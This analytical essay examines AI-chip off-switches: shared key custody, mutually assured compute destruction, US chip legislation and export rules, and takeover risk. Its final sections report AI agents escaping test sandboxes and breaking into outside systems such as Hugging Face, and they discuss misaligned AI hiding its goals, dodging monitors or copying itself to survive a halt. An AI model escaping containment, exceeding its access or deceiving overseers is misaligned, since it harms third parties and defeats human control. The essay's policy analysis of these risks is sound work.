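Two-party custody gives each rival some protection from the other, but it doesn't protect other countries if the two cooperate. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours about an AI Futures Project war game in which the AI systems did what their developers wanted, but the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. Europe and many Americans tried to stop them, without much success. A game can't show how likely this is, but it does show that a deadlock between two keyholders ends if they decide they have more to gain together.

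### Five holders and the number who must agree

Adding more keyholders makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the switch. Suppose five independent holders each have a 10% chance of being captured and, separately, a 10% chance of failing to act when a halt is justified, perhaps because of fear, delay or bad judgement.

If five holders can each halt the chips alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of being captured, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one is captured and could order a wrongful halt. Requiring more holders to agree lowers this risk quickly but makes a justified halt more likely to fail.

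| Holders who must agree to a halt | Chance that a wrongful halt is possible | Chance that a justified halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Two | 8% | 0.05% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

No number minimizes both the risk of allowing a wrongful halt and the risk of blocking a justified one. Three looks sensible if these errors are equally bad and a justified halt is about as likely to be needed as a wrongful one is to be attempted. Someone who mainly fears tyranny might prefer four, and someone who mainly fears an AI catastrophe might prefer two.

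These figures assume that the holders are independent. Suppose three of the five answer to one government, which has a 10% chance of being captured. Whoever captures it gets three votes, so the chance of a wrongful halt under the three-vote rule rises from 0.9% to 10%. If that government fails to act, the other two holders can't order a justified halt, so the chance of missing one also becomes 10%. The group is then no safer than a single holder, even if the treaty lists five separate offices.

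Shared equipment can have a similar effect. If all five governments use the same signing software, and there is a 2% chance that somebody can use a flaw in it to control all their signatures, the total risk of a wrongful halt is nearly 3%, with most of that coming from the software. Five separate governments would therefore also need different suppliers and staff.

Independent holders may be hard to find among the countries that matter most to chipmaking. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that all the companies and factories that make AI chips are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". In a group of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, Washington could put heavy pressure on the other four members. Adding China would bring in a member that Washington doesn't control, but China might block a halt for its own reasons.

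Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, and that even some large companies might bargain for a vote. This would add interests that neither Washington nor Beijing fully represents. It might also add approvers that are easier to bribe or hack, whereas the five-holder calculation assumes that all holders start out equally hard to capture.

The risk of a wrongful halt also depends on whether holders vote to stop chips or to keep them running. If a licence needs the signatures of all five holders, any one of them can halt every chip by refusing to sign. Unanimity then carries the 41% risk of a wrongful halt, not the 0.001% risk. If four signatures are needed, two refusals halt the chips. A majority rule requires three holders to halt the chips with either kind of vote.

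If custody is shared, one keyholder can stop a chip by refusing to renew its expiring licence. This is easy to miss because people often compare shared custody to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, where one officer's refusal keeps the missile in its silo.

Negotiations could push governments towards the riskier rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to want a veto over any rule that might harm them. That seems reasonable for new restrictions, but if the same states also had a veto over licence renewals, each of them could shut down the whole system. Kokotajlo wants the major powers to be able to destroy compute because they might not otherwise keep to the deal, but he doesn't want North Korea to have that ability. He expects complicated negotiations over who gets what access and thinks they could plausibly fail.

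### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

Plan A would give the United States and China power over each other's chips because the agreement would make a later race more dangerous. Companies would keep building data centres while the agreement held back AI research, so if the agreement collapsed, they would have far more computing power than when it began.

Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own figures to estimate how growth in compute would speed up an AI-driven surge in research. The world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make the surge about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

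Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to undo this build-up if the agreement fails. Each country could destroy or disable the data centres the other had built since signing, which would return both to roughly the compute they had before. Each would keep older chips in storage, out of the other's reach.

Plan A proposes two ways to do this. The technical one is the exchange of licences described above, in which each country's chips need regular codes from the other country.

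The physical way is for each country to build data centres where the other can reach them. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each country could send troops to seize the other's sites. The staff would presumably destroy the chips before the troops arrived, so neither country could use them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Virginia.

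He proposes using both because each covers a weakness in the other. An engineer might find a way around the codes, but faking a building's location is much harder. Having two methods makes a justified halt more likely to succeed, but it also gives someone who wants a wrongful halt two ways to carry it out. If each method had an independent 10% chance of misuse, the chance of at least one being misused would be 19%.

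The siting plan would, in effect, give the two host countries some power to halt chips as well. Mongolia could shut down or destroy American data centres on its territory, so the United States would have to worry about a coup there. Kokotajlo says Mongolia might also ask for part ownership and access to information about what the data centres were doing. He sees this as a reason for countries with no AI industry to volunteer.

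Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own politics. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen mainly because American forces could easily attack them there. Zvi doesn't think getting Canada to agree would be especially hard if the economics worked, and Kokotajlo would look for another country. Other countries may well want the money, but the choice is limited because a site must be easy for one rival to reach and hard for the owner to defend.

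The plan also gets harder with more than two powers. Forethought imagines that Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres near the United States and some near China. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe might also work together against the United States. Codes that require each country to get permission from all its rivals could solve this. But with five powers, any one of a country's four rivals could stop its chips. If each rival had an independent 10% chance of capture, there would be a 34% chance that at least one could be misused to stop them.

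### Unequal losses

The critic in *AI 2040* warns that a country less dependent on AI might accept the damage from a halt, even though a halt is supposed to be ruinous for both sides. Kokotajlo agrees that governments shouldn't be able to threaten each other's compute over a tariff, but he argues that retaliation would make a halt so damaging that governments would use it only to prevent something worse. This deterrent works only if the damage would be severe for both sides.

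According to Forethought, Plan A would leave the United States with 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China with 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. But the stored chips would match what each country had before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China 8%, so mutual destruction would raise the American advantage to ten to one.

China might therefore lose less of its economy than the United States and still come out much weaker in AI. A Chinese government that cared mainly about output might be tempted to halt the chips, while one that expected a race afterwards would have good reason not to. An American president, by contrast, might accept a deeper recession to recover a large lead in compute. Because the two countries depend on the chips to different degrees, equal access to the switch would not make them equally powerful, though the difference doesn't clearly favour either.

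Forethought adds that destroying the data centres would not be enough, because by then robots could quickly build new chip factories and replace the chips. Plan A would put factories and robots in zones that the rival could also destroy. This might make the losses more equal, since China leads in industrial robots. But Forethought estimates that most of the physical economy would then be at stake, and governments would be much less willing to carry out the threat.

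### Deciding when to carry out the threat

The critic also objects that a dangerous advance in AI gives no clear signal. Kokotajlo's main reply is that Plan A would publish logs of AI research as it happened. Government auditors who visited once a month might miss something or be fooled, but rival companies would watch the logs constantly and have a strong incentive to report a competitor.

This would help most with work that a company did openly and considered safe, and less against a government that falsified the logs. Forethought worries that such a government could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

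More warnings would not necessarily be more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one suspicious event in 100 is a real violation, and that monitors flag 95% of real violations and 5% of harmless events. Only about one alarm in six would then be real. A government would need time to work out which alarms were real, and it might not have much under mutually assured compute destruction.

By 2040, on Forethought's figures, a surge could be over before an investigation was finished. Even if it wasn't, the cheat could copy its AI models to a hidden location before losing its data centres. Licences would therefore have to expire very quickly. But Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switch, recommends licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips. That could give a cheat days to finish, but if licences lasted only an hour, an ordinary network failure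 would cause an economic crisis. If a surge takes less than a day, no licence length avoids both problems.

Friedman fears that exposed data centres would encourage governments to strike first, or to destroy the centres in response to a false alarm. Countries can hide some of their nuclear weapons, such as those on submarines, so they can wait out a crisis knowing they could still retaliate. A country with undefended data centres might feel it had to use them before it lost them.

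This objection seems stronger against the physical method than against the codes. A country that has lost all its data centres can still stop sending codes, so its rival can't escape retaliation just by striking first. But a rival that had secretly removed the locks from its own chips could attack without losing much, and a government that suspected this would have reason to act before it was sure.

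The opposite danger is that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country doesn't attack if it expects retaliation. Forethought points out that the same logic would discourage a country from enforcing Plan A. If the United States broke the agreement, China could halt American chips and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. A halt would do certain and immediate damage and leave China further behind. China would choose it only if it were convinced that a race might end in a takeover by misaligned AI.

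Kokotajlo accepts that the United States might call the others' bluff in this way. He says the world would still have gained several slower years to study the risks, and that governments would step in if they were frightened enough. If they didn't, that would suggest the danger was not so great.

The first half of this reply is more convincing than the second. A government might do nothing because it considered the risk small, or because it couldn't bear to lose half its economy. The more a country depended on AI, the greater the danger it might tolerate before acting. The threat would then be weakest in the later years of the agreement, when a surge would be fastest.

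Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres if they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat believable, but it would remove the last chance for a person to recognise a false alarm. It would also give whoever could alter the program control over whether the data centres are destroyed.

### Custody and theft

A keyholder also has to keep others from stealing its access. In 2024, US officials said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telephone companies, a breach that Ball blames partly on police wiretap access. The hackers copied data that included information police had requested under court orders, and the courts that could supervise the police had no authority over the hackers.

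The telephone hackers wanted to read information, whereas a thief who attacked an off-switch might want to stop chips or unlock them. If chips were designed to stop on command, a thief with a copy of the key could send the command. If they instead needed expiring licences, the thief could use the copy to issue licences to smugglers, but to stop chips would have to destroy the key, corrupt the signing software or block delivery of the licences.

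Protecting a key against destruction can make it easier to steal. Petrie recommends backups in several places, but each backup is another target. Splitting the key helps with both problems. If three of five holders must sign, a thief with two keys can't issue a licence, and the system still works after two keys are lost. The holders would need separate defences, though, because a hacker could use one shared flaw against all five.

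A copied key can also be hard to notice because the original still works. A foreign intelligence agency could keep its copy for years and use it only in a war. Replacing the key regularly would limit the damage, provided that chips could accept a new one. If engineers had fixed the matching code permanently inside each chip, the holders would have to either replace the chips or trust a lock that somebody else might be able to open. Using different keys for different batches, as Petrie suggests, would at least prevent one theft from affecting every chip.

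## Whether governments would keep the safeguards

Splitting a key among five holders protects people only while the governments involved keep it split. Supporters of chip-level controls propose other safeguards, such as private use of AI and a duty to publish research, but these also last only as long as governments honour them. A government could accept the safeguards, build the system and drop them later, or build it without them from the start.

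### The near-twin argument

The commenter under the critical essay *AI 2040* who doubted Plan A's privacy promise was arguing more generally that any plan to spread power has a similar version that leaves more of it with the companies and governments in charge. By this argument, anyone strong enough to carry out the original plan could choose the other version instead, and would gain by doing so.

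Rivalry between the American and Chinese governments doesn't necessarily protect the rest of the world, because their leaders could bargain with each other and leave it with nothing. The commenter compares relying on this rivalry to hoping that, if several misaligned AIs shared the world, some of them would side with humans. The AIs could make a deal with each other instead.

This threatens some safeguards more than others. Each rival government has a reason to enforce the shared ceiling on AI capabilities, but not to protect the privacy of the other's citizens. The duty to publish research is somewhere in between. Each government wants to see the other's research, but would be just as well informed if the two exchanged it secretly. The public would then lose the chance to look for hidden instructions in AI systems, and neither government would have a reason to object.

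Other countries might protect some privacy that the United States and China would not. Another commenter expects European governments to use European AI for state secrets and to audit it together so that none of them can spy on the rest. Private customers could then buy the same service. The critic doubts that governments would offer this protection to foreigners, or that any major power cares enough about privacy to compete over it.

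A safeguard that protects only a government's own citizens needs domestic defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 units of benefit by dropping the safeguard but loses 30 if it is then defeated in court or at an election. It is better off keeping the safeguard if it thinks the chance of defeat is above one in three. But dropping the safeguard may lower that chance, because a government that can read its opponents' plans is harder to vote out.

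The first commenter accepts that voters could in theory insist on the safeguards, but strongly doubts that American voters would. The commenter also admits that somebody might design a plan whose operators couldn't collude, but doesn't see how.

The argument is weaker where power is already divided, because "those in charge" are not one group with one interest. A senator who votes for an off-switch may be in opposition when the next president uses it. Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, stresses that Plan A would give control to Congress as well as the president. Because the plan moves slowly, he thinks institutions that have power at one stage could write rules that let them keep it at the next. That gives a legislature a selfish reason to prefer X. China has no independent legislature with a similar reason.

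### Whether every plan has a worse version

Alexander's own example of a worse version is a ban on open-weight models without the duty to publish research. In Plan A, the duty to publish is supposed to make up for the ban, because any company with enough compute could use the published research to build a comparable model, and no single government could decide what AI would say. A government that passed only the ban would remove one check on its power without adding the one meant to replace it.

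Kokotajlo replies that every other plan could turn authoritarian too, and asks whether the critic has any proposal for preventing that. He agrees that advanced AI concentrates power by default, but thinks Plan A resists this about as well as any other proposed plan, except perhaps a complete halt.

The commenter who raised the near-twin problem thinks only a halt avoids it, but a halt also has a near twin, in which governments stop everyone except themselves. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips, and might refuse to let anyone count those in their military data centres.

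Kokotajlo is right that having a worse version doesn't count against Plan A in particular, but the worse versions are not equally bad. A government that turned authoritarian without chip-level controls would have to seize data centres or put pressure on the companies that run them. If the controls already existed, it would inherit a working system for controlling the chips. Supporters of Plan A therefore need to show that it is better at its worst than the alternatives are at theirs, or that it is much less likely to go wrong.

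Alexander expects most of Plan A's disadvantages to arrive early anyway, "for stupid reasons". The chip rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 require checks on customers. By his account, chipmakers must also certify their customers' promises to tell the US government if they disclose the weights of AI models trained on the chips, and must send chips to an outside laboratory for performance checks. Alexander follows chip news a little and doesn't remember hearing about any of this.

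He uses the episode to show that Plan A's critics are inconsistent. The episode also supports the near-twin argument, because the government tightened its control over chips without any of Plan A's measures to spread power, and hardly anyone noticed. Voters can't defend a safeguard if they don't know the government has left it out.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for chip-level controls, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have some way to show whether they have been smuggled. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

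The mechanism need not be inside the chip. The options include data-centre inspections, statements from the company that owns the chips, and location verification. Under the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Secretary would choose among them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, emphasises that companies would prove where their chips were, so the government would not track the chips itself. But companies would have to tell the Commerce Department whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

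In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that the bill is too weak. It allows "periodic" inspections, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could move chips back before the inspectors arrived. It also gives the Commerce Department a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill.

Some of this weakness is reassuring for someone worried about a master switch, because an inspector who visits twice a year can't stop a chip. However, the committee's version requires the Commerce Department to assess "enhanced" mechanisms within two years, and lets the Secretary require them up to two years after that. If the bill became law in December 2026, the enhanced mechanisms could be compulsory by the end of 2030. The bill defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism" or a physical one.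 A future Secretary might argue that this covers an operating licence, and might be able to require one without another vote in Congress.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over 50 years. In November 2026, senators were considering adding it and two other chip bills. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to add three bills. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably among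 the three, but congressional leaders had not yet published the final text.

### What Nvidia says it can do

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed computer chips, says Nvidia's staff privately told him otherwise. He told MIT Technology Review in November that their reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

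Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone isn't enough evidence. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and says prototypes already work on H100 chips. The group also objects to the trade associations' demand for a global-scale test before the law requires the technology, because the associations oppose the law that would bring about such a test.

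Nvidia's actions have since weakened the industry's case. In October 2026 the company dismissed chip smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" compared with the compute China already had. On 30 November it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign cloud firms, saying the aim was to help combat smuggling. A country-level check therefore seems feasible, at least for customers who cooperate, though it is harder to make one that a determined smuggler can't fool.

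The same announcement shows how close Nvidia is to the US government. Nvidia said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery. It also created a national security team, led by a new vice president for global intelligence, whose members have worked in government and will deal with the intelligence agencies. The people who would discuss any request from Washington to stop a customer's chips already know each other, though this doesn't mean Nvidia would agree to one.

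### From tracking to operating licences

Foster wants to go beyond tracking. He told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check that the licence was valid before a chip could connect. The government would then be able to disable a chip by refusing its licence.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was already planning a bill to track chips and stop improperly licensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act took up the tracking, and Foster now hopes to add the licensing. He expects political pressure "in the wake of everything that's happened" to make companies check locations better. The congressman's plan may fail, but it shows how a location check can become a step towards an off-switch without anyone intending to seize power.

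In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. About 16 months later, Nvidia's own location software was no longer optional for some customers. It still only reports information, so it doesn't contradict Nvidia's position on kill switches, but being optional was one of the features that made such software seem harmless.

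### How China sees an American switch

Reber wrote days after the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Beijing wanted to discuss American efforts to track chips, along with other alleged security risks. A senior US official had just confirmed that Washington was exploring software or physical changes to make chips easier to locate.

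China complained about remote shutdown as well as tracking, according to a statement quoted by a reader under *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. The statement said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could do both. Another reader asked how this would work, since an AI chip sits inside a computer and does not usually handle network connections itself. That is a sensible objection to a remote command, but it would not apply to a chip that needed a new licence to keep working. Nobody has shown that the H20 had such a requirement.

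The accusation may have been partly a bargaining tactic, but it shows why American tracking would be hard to turn into a shared system. Chinese officials can't easily tell a chip that only reports its location from one that also needs permission to run, and they have little reason to trust an American promise about which kind they bought. They might accept a switch that they helped to design and could use themselves, but a mechanism that Washington designed to keep chips away from China is a poor starting point for a shared system.

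### Who controls the measures under way

The US government has also tightened its controls without changing the chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes an exception in those five countries for companies with American headquarters if the seller reports the transaction.

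A Brazilian company therefore needs the US government's permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can buy without permission. The table compares this rule with the tracking measures and Plan A.

| Measure | Who decides how it works | Could it stop a chip already in use? | Does a rival share control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's compulsory location software | Nvidia, which offers the records for US audits | No, according to Nvidia | No |
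| Chip Security Act | The US Commerce Secretary | Not through a location check alone | No |
| November 2026 export rule | The US Commerce Department | No, but it can block sales and cut off Chinese customers | No |
| Foster's planned operating licences | Presumably a US agency | Yes | He has not proposed it |
| Plan A's exchange of codes | The United States and China | Yes | Yes |

No rival shares control of any of the American measures. China's exclusion is to be expected, since the measures exist to keep chips away from it, and Washington never promised to share control. Brazil and Singapore have more reason to complain, because they have no say either and are not America's rivals. But a treaty could use much of the same equipment, and an American government that already had sole control would have to give that up to sign.

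### The SWIFT precedent

The international payments network SWIFT gives some idea of how governments treat a chokepoint once it exists. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, owned by its member banks, that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments across borders. Banks founded it in 1973 to replace slow telex messages, not to enable spying or sanctions.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began demanding SWIFT records to trace money going to terrorists. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2006. In 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to stop serving sanctioned Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to trade. The EU did the same to several Russian banks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

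SWIFT went from carrying messages to supplying intelligence and then to cutting off countries, without any new technology. Many people supported each new use at the time. A location check for chips could follow a similar course, from catching smugglers to monitoring foreign data centres and then to disabling some of them.

Shared control didn't prevent this, but it had some effect. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement to give the United States access to European banking data. It approved a revised version that July, with more protection for privacy. The parliament could insist on changes because the Americans needed its consent. But in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks even though the EU opposed the American sanctions.

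Governments have shown some restraint with SWIFT. They have generally kept exclusion for serious disputes, and most of the world's banks still use the network after more than 50 years. Excluded banks can also find other ways to send messages, and Russia and China have built their own systems. But a country whose chips stopped for lack of a licence would have no such alternative until it could replace them.

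### Building early or improvising in a crisis

If governments are likely to impose controls in an emergency anyway, designing them beforehand may be safer. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for acting early, mainly so that governments don't lose the ability to restrain AI. He lists 15 ways this might happen, such as smuggling, better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse and another six difficult to reverse. Since nobody knows where the points of no return are, he would rather governments acted too soon than too late.

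Delay could also make the eventual controls more intrusive. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 after two years at the slow end of that range, and about three at the fast end. Inspectors who could once have watched a few huge data centres would have to look for chips in ordinary offices.

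The change would be even greater once somebody had trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the trained model. Barnett points out that governments would then have to monitor how people use AI, which is much harder than monitoring who trains it. This is roughly what critics of strict controls fear most. Someone who cares about liberty therefore has a reason to support mild controls now if the alternative is severe ones later.

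But some of Barnett's controls are strict. He suggests that new chips should have to prove their location to function, with no way for the owner to turn the mechanism off. Whoever decides which locations are acceptable could then disable chips. He would also keep chipmaking in a few places, restrict small buyers' direct purchases and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies. Each of these measures makes chips easier to count, but also gives a few companies or governments more control over everyone else's access. Barnett writes that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. He focuses on governments being unable to restrain AI and doesn't consider how to stop them from misusing the power to do so.

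Improvising controls during an AI disaster would also be dangerous. A government would use whatever was available, such as orders to cloud companies, export bans or new firmware signed by Nvidia. It would have no time to negotiate shared keys with China or to build a chip that keeps hospitals running during a dispute. Officials could also present any limit on their powers as a threat to public safety.

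A small example comes from the autumn of 2026. On 11 November, IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that senators from both parties wanted tighter controls, and that allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive had increased their concern. The Commerce Department filed its new export rule on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Lawyers had expected only some of its provisions. By 26 November, Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four south-east Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report summarised in seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026). Executives called the process chaos, and banks withheld about $500 million in credit for one Singapore company's planned deal.

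Officials had presumably prepared much of November's rule before the scandal. Governments also don't always keep emergency powers. For example, the US government's ban on Claude Fable earlier in the year was temporary. Still, November's rule followed a scandal about smuggling. After an AI disaster that killed people, a government would probably move at least as fast and face less opposition.

Whether building controls early reduces the risk of capture depends on how likely such an emergency is. Suppose controls designed in advance, with shared keys and court review, had a 10% chance of capture, while controls improvised only if an emergency came had a 30% chance. Building early would carry less risk of capture only if the chance of an emergency was above one in three. If that chance was 20%, waiting would carry a 6% risk, against 10% for building early. These numbers are invented and leave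 out any catastrophe that early controls might prevent, but the example shows why people who expect a crisis find Barnett's advice more attractive than people who don't.

The calculation also assumes that a government that builds early will build the safeguards too. The American measures don't yet follow that pattern. Tracking is arriving first, operating licences may be next, and nobody in Congress has proposed giving another country a key. If a crisis came in 2029, the government might have a system that was built early but had no better safeguards than an improvised one. Plan A's supporters face this problem in particular because, as Alexander says, even in their scenario politicians don't take the plan seriously until 2028 or 2029, when AI is about to improve very quickly. They recommend cheap and reversible steps until then. A location check is reversible if it runs in software that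 the owner can remove, but much less so if it is part of the chip.

### What a court could prevent

As a safeguard, the law could require the government to persuade a judge before it stopped anything. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that under the bill the government could block an AI model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

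The bill concerned models, but Congress could apply the same test to chips. The test would prevent the government from halting chips over a tariff or a newspaper's reporting, provided judges were independent and the government obeyed them. But a law that covered only orders to stop would be of little use, because the government could stop a chip that needs an operating licence by not renewing the licence. The law would therefore have to require renewal unless a court approved a refusal.

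The test would also slow justified halts. If an AI-driven surge in research could be over in less than a day, as Forethought calculates for 2040, a full hearing would come too late. Congress could let officials halt chips immediately and require them to renew the licences after, say, three days unless a judge extended the halt. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, though three days without AI could do serious harm by then. A president might also time a halt for the week of an election.

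Courts are also more effective when somebody outside the government has to carry out the order. Today an official who wants an American's conversations with AI usually has to ask the company for them and give a legal reason. The official could lie about the reason, as another commenter under the *AI 2040* essay points out, but the company can still ask questions or go to court. Direct access through the hardware would let the official bypass the company. Similarly, if using an off-switch required Nvidia or a cloud company to withhold the licence, the company could challenge the order before any chips stopped, but a government with its own keys could stop them before anybody else knew.

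No American court could protect a Chinese data centre from a decision by Beijing, and foreign companies might struggle to bring a case in the United States. Two governments could agree to send disputes to an international tribunal, but it would have no police to enforce its rulings. The main protection between rivals would still be the threat of retaliation.

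## How the threat of misaligned AI changes the answer

Courts and the threat of retaliation restrain governments because governments have something to lose. A court order or a ruined economy might not deter a misaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control. Many supporters want an off-switch mainly because of this danger, but that danger also makes the switch riskier to build, because the AI could try to take it over.

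### Takeover as power concentration

If an AI system took over the world, power would be more concentrated than under any human dictator. Dictators die and quarrel with their deputies, but an AI that ran the armies and factories could copy itself and would need no human help. A halt that prevented this would therefore leave power less concentrated, even if only a few governments could order it.

How much this matters depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A.

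The Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it rates that risk as low if the world builds an off-switch and eventually uses it, and high if today's light regulation continues. It rates the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a permanent global dictatorship, as medium in both cases. By these ratings, building and using an off-switch makes losing control less likely without making lock-in more likely.

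The ratings are broad judgements from a group that wants a halt, and the group's "off-switch" includes laws and inspectors as well as hardware. Someone who thinks AI will probably stay under control has much less to gain from the switch and would still face the risk of a government misusing it.

### What a halt needs to work

An off-switch can stop a dangerous AI only if the AI runs on chips that the switch covers, people notice the danger in time, and they are willing to accept the losses from stopping it. Suppose, for illustration, that these conditions are independent and have chances of 90%, 50% and 50%. The switch would then work about 22% of the time. Covering every chip would raise this only to 25%, while raising the chance of noticing to 80% would raise it to 36%.

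Plan A's search for chips aims to find 98.5% of them. At the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5% would have equalled about 300,000 H100s. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a rogue AI could survive a halt by copying itself onto some of the chips the search missed. It would have less compute than before, but the people trying to stop it might also have lost access to compute.

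*Noticing in time.* The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how slowly people can react. It began during tests of hacking ability, when OpenAI's agents got out of the isolated environment that was meant to contain them. OpenAI has published a timeline in its technical report on the incident:

- Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission during other work.
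- On 27 June, security software raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut the service down and added protections, and the tests resumed two days later.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
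- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity, and it began containing the incident the next day.

Containment therefore began 23 days after the alert and a week after the break-in ended. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but it had also missed early signs. One agent spent roughly 60 hours in the company's system before the main attack, which involved over 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

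The agents ran in OpenAI's own research environment, so the company could have ended the tests at any time without chip-level controls. It didn't understand early on what the agents were doing, and it didn't decide to stop them. A foreign government with an off-switch would probably have known even less. The incident is good evidence for closer monitoring, but only indirect evidence for giving outsiders an off-switch. It would have been stronger evidence for an outside off-switch if OpenAI had refused to act, or if the agents had copied themselves to chips it didn't control.

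OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve the tests, so the incident doesn't show an AI seeking power for its own sake either. The company had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, and most of the activity came from a research model it never intended to release. Kokotajlo still regards the incident as a real loss of control and expects AIs with longer-term goals to fail much more ambitiously. He also worries about failures that stay hidden, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well until it no longer had to.

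Companies can also overlook incidents for months. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found only after it came across more transcripts in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

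*Willingness to stop.* On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the activity by ending one test, but they let it run. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that after the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). That suggests companies will accept some disruption after a scare. Halting a whole country's AI chips would be vastly more disruptive, especially once hospitals and power companies depended on them. Governments would probably act sooner if they could stop a single model or data centre, though such a precise switch is also easier to abuse.

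### Whether an AI would stop when told

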